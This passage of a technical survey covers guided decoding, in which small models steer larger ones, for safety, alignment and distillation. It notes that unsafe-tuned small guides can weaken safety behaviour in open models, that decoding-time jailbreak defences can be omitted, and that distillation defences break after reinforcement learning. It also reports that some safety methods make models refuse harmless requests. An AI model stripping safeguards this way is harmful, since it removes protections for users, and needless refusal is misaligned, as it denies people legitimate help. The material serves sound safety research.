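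Search's ceiling on drift protects against the rare nonsense tokens that a large ratio can promote, because search can only choose tokens the large model has generated, but it also blocks useful changes. If the large model gives a needed format marker a probability of 0.0002, there is only about a 0.3% chance that any of 16 candidates contains it at the right place. Search is therefore better for improving a model that already answers in roughly the right way, while offsets are better for getting an untuned model to use a new format. Search also takes much more computation. For a 300-token answer, the large model generates 4,800 tokens in a search with W and K at 4, but only 300 with offsets.

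## Alignment with human preferences, safety behaviour and misuse

Developers tune chat models to be both helpful and harmless, and these goals can conflict. A helpful answer to "How can I steal my neighbor's guitars?" would also be harmful. Ordinary tuning fixes the balance between the two goals, so changing it requires retraining the model. Guided decoding can instead set the balance while the model is in use.

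### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

In the emulated fine-tuning experiments, Mitchell and colleagues made two tuned copies of Llama 2 7B. They used direct preference optimization to tune one purely for helpfulness and the other purely for harmlessness. Subtracting the untuned 7B model from each copy gives two offsets, which a weight λ between 0 and 1 combines:

guided logit = large logit + λ × helpfulness offset + (1 − λ) × harmlessness offset

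Suppose the next token either begins an answer to a doubtful request or begins a refusal.

| | Answer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Small untuned model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Small model tuned for helpfulness | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Small model tuned for harmlessness | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Guided distribution, λ = 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Guided distribution, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guided distribution, λ = 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

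Mitchell and colleagues varied λ and had GPT-4 judge how helpful the answers were and how many of them were harmful. The results formed a smooth curve in which more helpful settings also produced more harmful answers. Replacing the 7B model being steered with the 70B model, while keeping the same two small tuned models, improved the whole curve, giving more helpful answers at the same rate of harm.

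A smooth curve of averages doesn't show that individual answers become more moderate. In the table, setting λ to 0.5 makes the model refuse half the time and comply the other half. Over many prompts, its average would look the same as that of a model that always gives a sensible compromise.

### GenARM

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model specifically to guide a larger one, whereas offsets come from models tuned to write text. An ordinary reward model gives a finished answer a single score, which is little help in choosing the next token. Some earlier methods applied such a model to unfinished answers, although it was trained only on complete ones. Others generated a continuation for every candidate token and scored the result, which is slow.

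GenARM's reward model is itself a language model, and its reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens. Every token therefore has its own reward. The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people or another model preferred. Training minimizes

−log σ(b × (log-probability of the better answer − log-probability of the worse answer))

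where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and b is a scale setting. With b at 0.05 and log-probabilities of −40 and −60, the difference is 20, σ gives 0.73 and the error is 0.31. If training widens the difference to 60, the error falls to 0.05.

During decoding, the program multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability, raised to a power that sets how strongly the reward model steers the output. This takes two models instead of three, but there is no small untuned model to cancel out the reward model's gaps in knowledge. Training also only compares answers with each other, so an error that both answers share can stay in the scores.

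Xu and colleagues prove that this form of reward can, in principle, express the same preferences as any other reward over whole answers. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward changes no preferences, and for any reward there is a constant that turns the rewards into log-probabilities. The proof applies to whole answers and allows any probability distribution. It does not establish that a 7B network can learn the right distribution, and GenARM's decoder still normalises token by token, which introduces error.

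In a test with a 7B guide and a 7B model, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers 48% of the time and a directly tuned model's answers 45% of the time. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 131 seconds for a method that tries out continuations.

Xu and colleagues tested weak-to-strong guidance on the Tulu 2 family. They trained a 7B reward model on the UltraFeedback preference data and used it to steer instruction-tuned models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared each steered model with a version that its developers had tuned directly on preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, GenARM beat direct tuning at 7B, nearly matched it at 13B and closed more than 70% of the gap at 70B. It also beat best-of-16 at every size. The test was harder than most of the proxy-tuning benchmarks because the large models could already follow instructions, and the guide had to improve on that.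 GenARM closed less of the gap at larger sizes, which suggests that a 7B guide becomes less adequate as the steered model grows.

GenARM can also combine several reward models, each with its own strength. Guiding a 7B Alpaca model with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness gave better trade-offs than averaging the weights of two specialised models, and about as good as repeating reinforcement learning for each balance. Two 7B guides also steered a 65B model along both dimensions, though Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to tune a 65B model for comparison. In one example, the models were asked how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. The model tuned for helpfulness explained how, and the one tuned for harmlessness only objected. With equal strengths, GenARM combined both aims in a single answer, advising against impersonation and suggesting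 quoting the official account or running a parody account.

Each added preference requires running another model. According to *UniARM* (2026), a successor called *PARM* (2025) avoids this by mixing preference-specific parts of a single reward model's parameters.

### Intervening only when an answer looks unsafe

Offsets and token rewards adjust the scores at every step, including when someone asks for a recipe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, try to leave safe answers alone. Their method estimates, for each candidate token, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the large model continues from there. It works as follows:

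1. Draw several candidate tokens from the large model.
2. Accept the first one whose estimated safety is at or above a threshold.
3. If none passes, use the candidate with the highest estimate.

Suppose the large model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with safety estimates of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2. A safety threshold of 0.5 excludes the last token, and renormalising raises the probabilities of the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. Their ratio stays the same, so the filter does not favour either acceptable token over the other.

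The threshold also limits needless interventions. If every prompt has the same probability *p* of a safe answer without the filter, and the threshold is *c*, the filter would interrupt at most this share of the answers that were going to be safe anyway:

(c ÷ (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) ÷ p)

With *p* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.3, the limit is 4.8%. This limit holds only if the safety probabilities are exact. Real estimates contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues restore a guarantee by setting the threshold on a separate collection of safe answers.

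The table gives the share of harmless answers on three sets of prompts. Controlled decoding, a competing method, multiplies each token's probability by an exponential of its safety estimate, as guided decoding does with offsets.

| Prompts | No intervention | Controlled decoding | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

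Across a range of settings, the filter's answers also stayed closer to the original model's than the rival methods' answers did, and were about as helpful. But the settings behind this table permitted interventions in 45%, 85% and 65% of answers that were already safe, which is hardly selective, even if many of those interventions replaced a single token. The same 8B model labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect how that particular model rates safety.

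A small network produces the safety estimates from the large model's internal states. This requires more access to the large model than an offset does, but it lets the small network use information the large model has already computed.

### The cost in usefulness and needless refusals

A method that makes a model refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for eight methods on four models from 7B to 70B. Their definition of "training-free" excludes tuned guides, so the most similar method they tested is ROSE, which runs the same model a second time with a prompt designed to bring out bad behaviour and subtracts the resulting scores. The table gives some of their results for Mistral 7B. The benign requests come from XSTest, a set of harmless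 questions that sound dangerous.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Conversation score (of 10) | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 9% | 8.2 | 55.6% |
| Safety instructions from Llama 2 | 90.0% | 23% | 7.8 | 52.1% |
| Goal prioritisation (policy and examples in the prompt) | 99.0% | 38% | 8.9 | 32.8% |
| Intention analysis (model first assesses the user's aim) | 99.0% | 36% | 7.4 | 30.1% |
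| ROSE | 82.5% | 12% | 7.2 | 52.4% |

The prompts that stopped nearly all harmful answers also quadrupled needless refusals and lowered scores on exam questions by more than 20 points. ROSE had smaller benefits and drawbacks. The drawbacks of the safety instructions were worse for Llama 2 7B, which was already cautious. They raised its refusals of harmful requests from 98.5% to 100%, but its refusals of benign ones from 40% to 91%. The refusal figures are approximate because Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases.

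ROSE made newer models refuse fewer harmful requests. With Llama 3.1 70B, the refusal rate fell from 88% to 70%. Si and colleagues suspect this is because prompting can hardly make Llama 3 behave unsafely, so there is little bad behaviour to subtract. A small model tuned to behave badly would avoid this problem, but it would have to be trained first. ROSE also more than doubled the time per answer on Llama 2 7B, from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds.

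Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) provide more direct evidence on small guides in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. They used a safety-tuned model with 1.1 billion parameters to steer Llama 2 13B Chat. At low strength, the guide did not reliably stop harmful answers already under way, but steering at high strength made the larger model much worse at arithmetic word problems.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in ability between the two models, but the formula probably contributed. It moves the large model's probabilities towards those of the small tuned model, without subtracting those of a small untuned model. At a strength of 1, it gives the small tuned model's probabilities, so the large model does arithmetic no better than the small one. Subtracting the untuned model's probabilities would have cancelled much of that weakness, so the result is a warning about guiding with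 a tuned model alone more than about guided decoding in its usual form.

### Whether a weak guide can align a stronger model

Many norms require little expertise, so a small model can learn to avoid insults, decline an obviously criminal request or answer politely. With the small model as its guide, a large model can follow these preferences while supplying knowledge that the guide lacks. The toxicity results from DExperts and proxy-tuning support this, since small guides were enough to reduce toxicity.

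However, a small model can't steer a large one towards the better of two answers if it can't distinguish them. Suppose the two answers are a secure program and one with a subtle flaw. Tuning changes the small model's probabilities for both by about the same factor, so the offsets are about equal, and a large model that tends to write the flawed program will still do so under guidance. All the tests in this section use requests and answers that GPT-4 or a smaller model can assess, so they provide almost no evidence about such cases.

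The guide's mistakes also matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but contains phrases that make the guide score it above all the others. A program that picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers will return one of these bad answers 1.6% of the time. If it picks from 1,000, that rises to 63%. More search raises the score but lowers the quality, which is the over-optimisation that Zhou and colleagues warned about in weak-to-strong search.

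Einbinder and colleagues prove a related bound for methods that multiply probabilities by an exponential with strength λ. If no token's score is wrong by more than η, the errors can shift at most tanh(λη/2) of the probability at any step. The same algebra applies to offsets, with alpha as the strength. An error of 0.5 in the offsets can shift up to 24% of the probability at a strength of 1, and up to 64% at a strength of 3.

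Their filter is less sensitive to errors, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. With added random noise twice as large as the normal variation in the safety estimates, between 87.5% and 94.5% of answers were still harmless. But random errors are a mild test, since they differ from token to token and partly cancel out. A guide's own mistakes are likely to recur throughout an answer, and a harmful token that the guide rates as safe passes the filter unchanged.

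One reply is that the KL penalty described earlier limits the damage by keeping the output close to the large model's own distribution. Nonsense that happens to score well remains unlikely if the large model would almost never write it. This argument is strongest for best-of-N, because that method has a fixed limit on how far its output can drift from the large model's distribution.

Staying close to the large model gives less protection when the guide adds an offset at each token, because small errors add up. If the guide wrongly scores one way of answering 0.1 higher per token, the total over 100 tokens is 10, which multiplies that answer's odds in the target distribution by about 22,000. The protection also depends on how safe the large model is, and an untuned model may readily answer dangerous questions. Under best-of-16, a harmful answer with a probability of 1% can reach 15% if the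 guide scores it highest.

A weak guide can therefore reasonably be used to pass on norms it has learned well, if the large model already behaves acceptably and the guidance is moderate. It is a poor substitute for supervision in areas where the large model knows much more than the guide. No experiment described here steers a large model strongly toward high scores from a small guide and then has a more capable judge check whether the outputs exploit the guide's errors, so the strength at which guidance starts to do harm is unknown.

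### Misuse and access to scores

The arithmetic works for any behaviour that tuning can produce, including unsafe behaviour. Lu and colleagues report in their survey that small models tuned to be unsafe can weaken the safety behaviour of larger open models.

Safety training alone can't protect a model whose token scores are fully exposed. It changes which tokens score highly, but whoever runs the decoding program decides how to use those scores. Developers of open models can't take this control back after release. People who have the weights can also retrain the model, so guided decoding adds to an existing risk, mainly by reducing the computation needed to change the behaviour of very large models.

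A company that serves a model through an interface can withhold most of the scores, run the decoding itself and check the finished text. This lowers the risk but also blocks legitimate uses, such as a hospital adding its own terminology with a pair of small medical models or a researcher testing a new preference model on the best available system. As a compromise, a provider could run a customer's guide on its own servers and apply safety checks after the guide's offset, but it would have to vet the guides and pay for the extra computation.

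### Defences during decoding

Some defences use similar arithmetic to make models safer. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) describes systems that monitor next-token probabilities and raise the scores of refusals when the probabilities shift towards unsafe text. An earlier method, SafeDecoding, combines a model with a safety-tuned copy, but only for the first few tokens of an answer.

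Wang and colleagues designed their method for a weakness of many chat models, whose safety training mostly affects the opening words. Once an answer has begun without a refusal, such a model tends to continue. Their small guide has extra training in stopping partway through a harmful answer. Because a fixed strength gave poor results, the program changes its behaviour according to how well the two models agree:

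1. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model scores them in one pass, as in speculative decoding.
2. The program combines the two models' probabilities and accepts or replaces each drafted token.
3. At regular intervals, it calculates the share of recent tokens that it accepted from the draft.
4. If the share is high, the request is probably benign. The program then chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, or relies on the large model when its favourites are not among them.
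5. If the share is low, the program chooses among tokens that either model ranks highly. A refusal can now win even if the large model considered it unlikely.

They measured clearly lower agreement between the two models on harmful requests than on word problems, especially near the start of an answer. They report that the method made the large model safer, kept it helpful on benign requests and sped up generation. For Vicuna, an older chat model with weak safeguards, it worked better than tuning the model directly for safety. Disagreement is an imperfect signal, though, because the small model may also disagree with the large one on a difficult but harmless question that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

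These defences protect a service against its users' prompts, but they can't protect open weights, because anyone who runs the model independently can leave the defence out of the decoding program. A safeguard for open models has to be part of the weights. One possibility is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, since a small guide can change how a large model behaves but can't supply knowledge that neither model has.

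## Distillation: training the guided behaviour into a model, and protecting a model from being copied

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the text or probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a small, cheap version of a large model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that assigns a picture a probability of 0.9 of being a dog, 0.06 of being a wolf and one in ten billion of being a turtle. A student can learn from these probabilities that dogs look more like wolves than like turtles, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

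Distillation can also make guidance permanent. Training the large model as the student changes its weights so that it learns the guided behaviour and can then run without the small pair.

### Training on guided text

The simplest approach is to run guided decoding on many prompts, save the answers and fine-tune the large model on them. The small models are then needed only to generate the training data. A model with a different vocabulary can learn from the same answers, because they are ordinary text.

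If the training works perfectly, the student reproduces the distribution that the text came from, including its errors. In the example with tokens A, B and C, the student would give B a probability of 0.607 whether or not B is correct. It would also reproduce the error caused by choosing token by token. A developer can reduce both problems before training, for example by using sequential Monte Carlo to generate the answers or by discarding mathematics solutions that fail an automatic check. These steps are slow, but the developer runs them only once.

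Training on another model's text has a further weakness, called exposure bias. When the student makes a mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text that may not have been in its training data.

### Weak-to-strong preference optimization

A developer can also skip the guided text and train directly on the small pair's log-ratio, which earlier served as an implicit reward. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, do this with a fixed collection of existing answers. For each answer *y*, their method (WSPO) minimizes

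(γ × log(large trained(*y*) ÷ large original(*y*)) − log(small tuned(*y*) ÷ small untuned(*y*)))² ÷ length of *y*

Training adjusts the large model until its log-ratio for each answer, multiplied by γ, matches the small pair's fixed log-ratio. Suppose tuning made an answer 20 times as likely in the small model, a log-ratio of about 3. If γ is 1, training should also make the answer 20 times as likely in the large model. If γ is 0.5, the large model's log-ratio should be about 6, which makes the answer about 400 times as likely. The guidance strength α is therefore 1 ÷ γ.

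The formula leaves out Z, the total that the probabilities are divided by so that they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues argue that Z will be close to 1 because the trained model has to remain a valid distribution. That is doubtful at high strengths. In the A, B, C example, Z is 0.865 when γ is 1 but about 81 when γ is 0.1, and the formula would then give B a probability of 81. Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so training can get much closer to the change the formula specifies for the answers in the collection, but the resulting model need not match the target distribution.

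Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.1 in their main chat experiments. The small pair consisted of one model, either a 1.5B Qwen2 or a 1B Llama, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a comparison-based tuning method. The table gives win rates in percent on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Large model | Small model, before and after DPO | Large model, before | Large model, DPO | Large model, WSPO |
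|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, tuned on sample conversations | 0.9, 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 2.4, 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.6, 11.2 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 |

The Llama result is the most surprising, because DPO made the small model slightly worse on this test, yet the large model gained nine points from the change. Longer answers don't seem to explain the gains. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, Qwen2 7B Instruct rose from 30.7% to 47.0%. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, barely changed, going from 69.9% to 69.4%.

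Part of WSPO's advantage over DPO comes from its high strength. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the small pair with the 7B model's own versions before and after DPO. With a different judge, DPO scored 11.2%, while WSPO scored 10.9% at γ = 1 and 15.3% at the stronger setting of γ = 0.1. But the 1.5B pair reached 27.7% with the same judge, and Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain why a weak model's alignment grows when it is transferred to a stronger one.

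A strength of 10 would probably ruin text in guided decoding. WSPO may tolerate it because training scores only existing, mostly fluent answers, in which nonsense tokens with enormous ratios rarely appear. WSPO also improved Qwen2 7B Instruct when Zhu and colleagues trained the model only on answers that had lost a comparison. Its win rate rose from 34.4% to 40.3%, compared with 45.2% for training on preferred answers.

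The method was much less successful at turning a pretrained model into a chat model in one step. The offset between the pretrained and instruction-tuned 1.5B models raised the pretrained 7B model's win rate only from 7.7% to 9.3%.

### Training on the large model's own text

On-policy distillation avoids exposure bias by having the student write the answers during training. After each answer, the program gives every token a reward of log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability). Averaged over the student's choices, this reward equals the negative KL divergence of the student from the teacher. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) notes that calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation, so programs can use only the tokens the student picked.

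If the guided distribution is the teacher in the A, B, C example and the student starts with the large model's probabilities, B initially has a reward of log(0.607 ÷ 0.3), or 0.70, and A has one of −0.77. Both rewards approach zero as the student gets closer to the guided distribution.

In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way. Their small pair was Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. They compared the result with a student that imitated the small tuned model directly. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests and three code tests.

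| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 4B tuned, alone | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| 8B, before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 45.7 | 59.7 |
| 8B, on-policy imitation of the 4B tuned model | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| 8B, trained towards the guided distribution | 51.8 | 60.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, presumably on the 4B model's solutions, did about as well as on-policy imitation, so most of the improvement came from the choice of teacher. The student trained towards the guided distribution also beat the small tuned model on mathematics. On code, it fell just short of the small model, as proxy-tuning had in most of its code tests.

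After training the model on mathematics, Yu and colleagues tested its other abilities. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the small tuned model's 51.8%. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 26.3% to 27.0%, while direct imitation lowered it to 25.9%, but the differences on this test are too small to show much.

The pair does not have to include a newly tuned model. Yu and colleagues raised the 8B student's mathematics average from 17.0% to 23.0% using the difference between the ordinary 4B and 0.6B models, both weaker than the student. When the pair was a single 4B model given a correct hint and then a wrong one, the average rose from 17.0% to 18.4%.

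### The offset as a reward

Other methods use the offset as the reward. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) subtracts the log-probability of the teacher's base model from that of the teacher, which leaves the effect of later training. This reward contains no term for the student, so it doesn't shrink as the student learns. In the A, B, C example, B would keep a reward of 0.560, and the best student would write B every time. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) describes how to deal with this by centring the rewards and adding a condition based on the usual comparison of teacher and student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also transfers only the change that reinforcement learning made in a small teacher, and argues that copying the teacher's final probabilities would also transfer its limits.

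Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, an expanded version of a paper first called *Proxy Exploration and Reusable Guidance*, add a penalty instead. Their method has three stages:

1. A small model explores through reinforcement learning.
2. The program keeps the small model's original and tuned versions. Their difference in log-probability is the update signal, which is the same as the offset.
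3. The large model writes its own answers, and training rewards each token by

offset − λ × log(large trained ÷ large original)

For a single position, the best distribution is the guided distribution with a strength of 1 ÷ λ. Yu and colleagues use this same distribution as their teacher when their strength is also 1 ÷ λ. The optimum for whole answers could be different if training credited each token with the rewards of all later tokens. At λ = 1, it would then be the target distribution, and the model in the two-step example would learn to avoid the opening X. Fu and colleagues score each position separately, so their optimum is the distribution that guided decoding already samples from.

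They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to train Qwen3-8B. The table gives their average scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| 1.7B tuned, alone | 25.5 | 29.0 | 46.3 |
| 8B, imitating the 1.7B tuned model | 28.3 | 35.8 | 47.7 |
| 8B, trained on the 1.7B offset | 36.6 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| 4B tuned, alone | 46.5 | 29.9 | 56.1 |
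| 8B, imitating the 4B tuned model | 43.6 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| 8B, trained on the 4B offset | 47.5 | 35.3 | 56.3 |

The offset beat imitation in every case except instruction-following with the 1.7B model. On code, it also made the large model perform much better than the small tuned one. The best offset strength for mathematics was about 0.9 with the 4B pair and 0.6 with the 1.7B pair, so the weaker guide worked best with less influence.

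Fu and colleagues also trained the 8B model directly with 400 steps of reinforcement learning, which gave an average mathematics score of 44.5. By that measure, the 1.7B offset closed 71% of the gap and the 4B offset closed 111%. Their training curves are less favourable, with the directly trained model staying ahead until the 4B model has explored for 1,200 steps instead of 500.

Because Fu and colleagues had also trained the 8B model directly, they could test whether tuning changes large and small models in the same way. They took 2,048 answers by the original 8B model and compared, token by token, how training had changed the log-probabilities of the 8B and 1.7B models. The median correlation between the changes was 0.64, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.32, so the order of the tokens was much less similar across the two sizes than 0.64 suggests. Direct imitation uses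 a different signal, the small tuned model's log-probabilities minus the original 8B model's, and the median correlation between that signal and the 8B model's change was 0.47.

An offset from one model family can also improve a model from another. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B is a mathematics model built on the older Qwen2.5-7B, and the offset between them raised Qwen3-8B's average to 52.5, compared with 44.1 for imitating Skywork directly. Fu and colleagues also trained on three 1.7B offsets together. Compared with separate training, this raised mathematics and code scores by one or two points but lowered instruction-following from 45.1 to 38.8.

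### Compared with guidance during decoding

None of these papers includes guided decoding with the same pair of models in its main comparisons, so it is unclear whether training or guided decoding gives better answers. In theory the two should give similar results, since training aims at the distribution that guided decoding samples from. Training may smooth out noise in the offsets for rare tokens, which guided decoding applies unchanged, but it may also fail to reproduce the full effect of the guidance.

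Training the guided behaviour into the large model removes the extra computation during decoding, but it requires the model's weights and enough hardware to update them. Fu and colleagues took about 25 hours on eight A100 processors to transfer an offset from a 4B model to the 8B model, compared with 165 hours for direct reinforcement learning.

The 25 hours exclude the small model's exploration, which took 193 hours for 500 steps. A step took 23.2 minutes with the 4B model and 24.8 minutes with the 8B model, so using the smaller one saved little time. For a single large model, exploration and transfer together took 218 hours, longer than direct training. The method saves time if a suitable pair already exists or if several large models can use the same pair. Fu and colleagues estimate that 500 steps of exploration save time overall when at least two large models use the result, and 1,200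 steps when at least four do.

Guided decoding is also easier to adjust. A program can change the strength for each request, switch to another pair or turn guidance off. Guidance trained into a model has one fixed strength, and changing it means training again from a saved copy of the original weights.

### Antidistillation sampling

Outsiders can also use distillation to copy a model, by collecting its answers and training their own model on them. The long solutions that reasoning models write are especially useful for this. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) uses an offset from a pair of small models to make such answers less useful as training data. Here the large model is the teacher, which its owner wants to protect, and the student is the imitator's model. The owner doesn't know which student the imitator will use, so the method uses a small proxy student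 in its place.

The method first measures the proxy's error on a task, such as solving mathematics problems, and calculates the gradient *g*, the direction in weight space in which the error grows fastest. It then makes a second copy of the proxy with its weights shifted a tiny distance ε in that direction. This copy is very slightly worse at the task. For each new token, both copies and the teacher read the text so far, and the program samples from

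log teacher probability ÷ τ + λ × (log shifted proxy probability − log proxy probability) ÷ ε

after renormalising. Here τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the protection. At a temperature of 1, this is guided decoding with the shifted proxy as the small tuned model, the original proxy as the untuned one, and an alpha of λ ÷ ε. Savani and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, so a λ of 0.00248 means an alpha of about 25. Suppose the shift raises a token's probability in the proxy from 0.200 to 0.201. The offset is 0.005, and multiplying by 25 raises the token's odds in the teacher by about 13%.

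The aim is to favour tokens that would harm a student trained on them. Testing this directly would mean training the proxy on each token in the vocabulary and measuring its error every time. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a symmetry. For a very small training step, the increase in error is proportional to

*g* · (gradient of the token's log-probability)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The same product gives the change in the token's log-probability when the weights move along *g*. A token that becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse is therefore also a token that makes the proxy worse when it learns to write it. The owner calculates *g* once, and each new token then needs only one pass through each copy of the proxy.

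In the main experiment, the teacher was a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The baseline was raising the teacher's temperature, which also makes its answers worse as training data. This pushed the student below its accuracy before distillation only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still had 70% accuracy when the student fell that far. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a milder setting on GSM8K word problems, where the teacher's accuracy dropped by 20% and the student's by about 40%.

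This harms honest customers a lot, and more than the drop in accuracy suggests. In sample answers published by Savani and colleagues, the text is nearly normal when the teacher's accuracy is 82%. At 71%, one solution reaches the right answer only after repeating the word "fiber" over and over and claiming that the model's job is to provide XML-RPC requests. At 28%, long stretches are gibberish. An imitator could filter out answers like these or keep only the clean final part. The model's owner could hide the reasoning from everyone, but that alone makes copying harder, even without changing the sampling.

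The protection's two passes through a 3B proxy also add roughly 86% to the computation of a 7B teacher, but only about 9% to that of a 70B teacher.

The Llama student shows that a proxy from one model family can protect against a student from another, at least when both have 3 billion parameters. It is less clear whether the harm to the student lasts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-0.5B student on answers from a 1.5B teacher at three levels of protection, again with Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy, and then applied reinforcement learning. As its title states, the defences easily broke. Reinforcement learning rewards the student for correct answers, so it can correct bad habits learned from the teacher's text. An imitator can use it wherever a program can check the answers, as with the mathematics problems that Savani and colleagues set out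 to protect.
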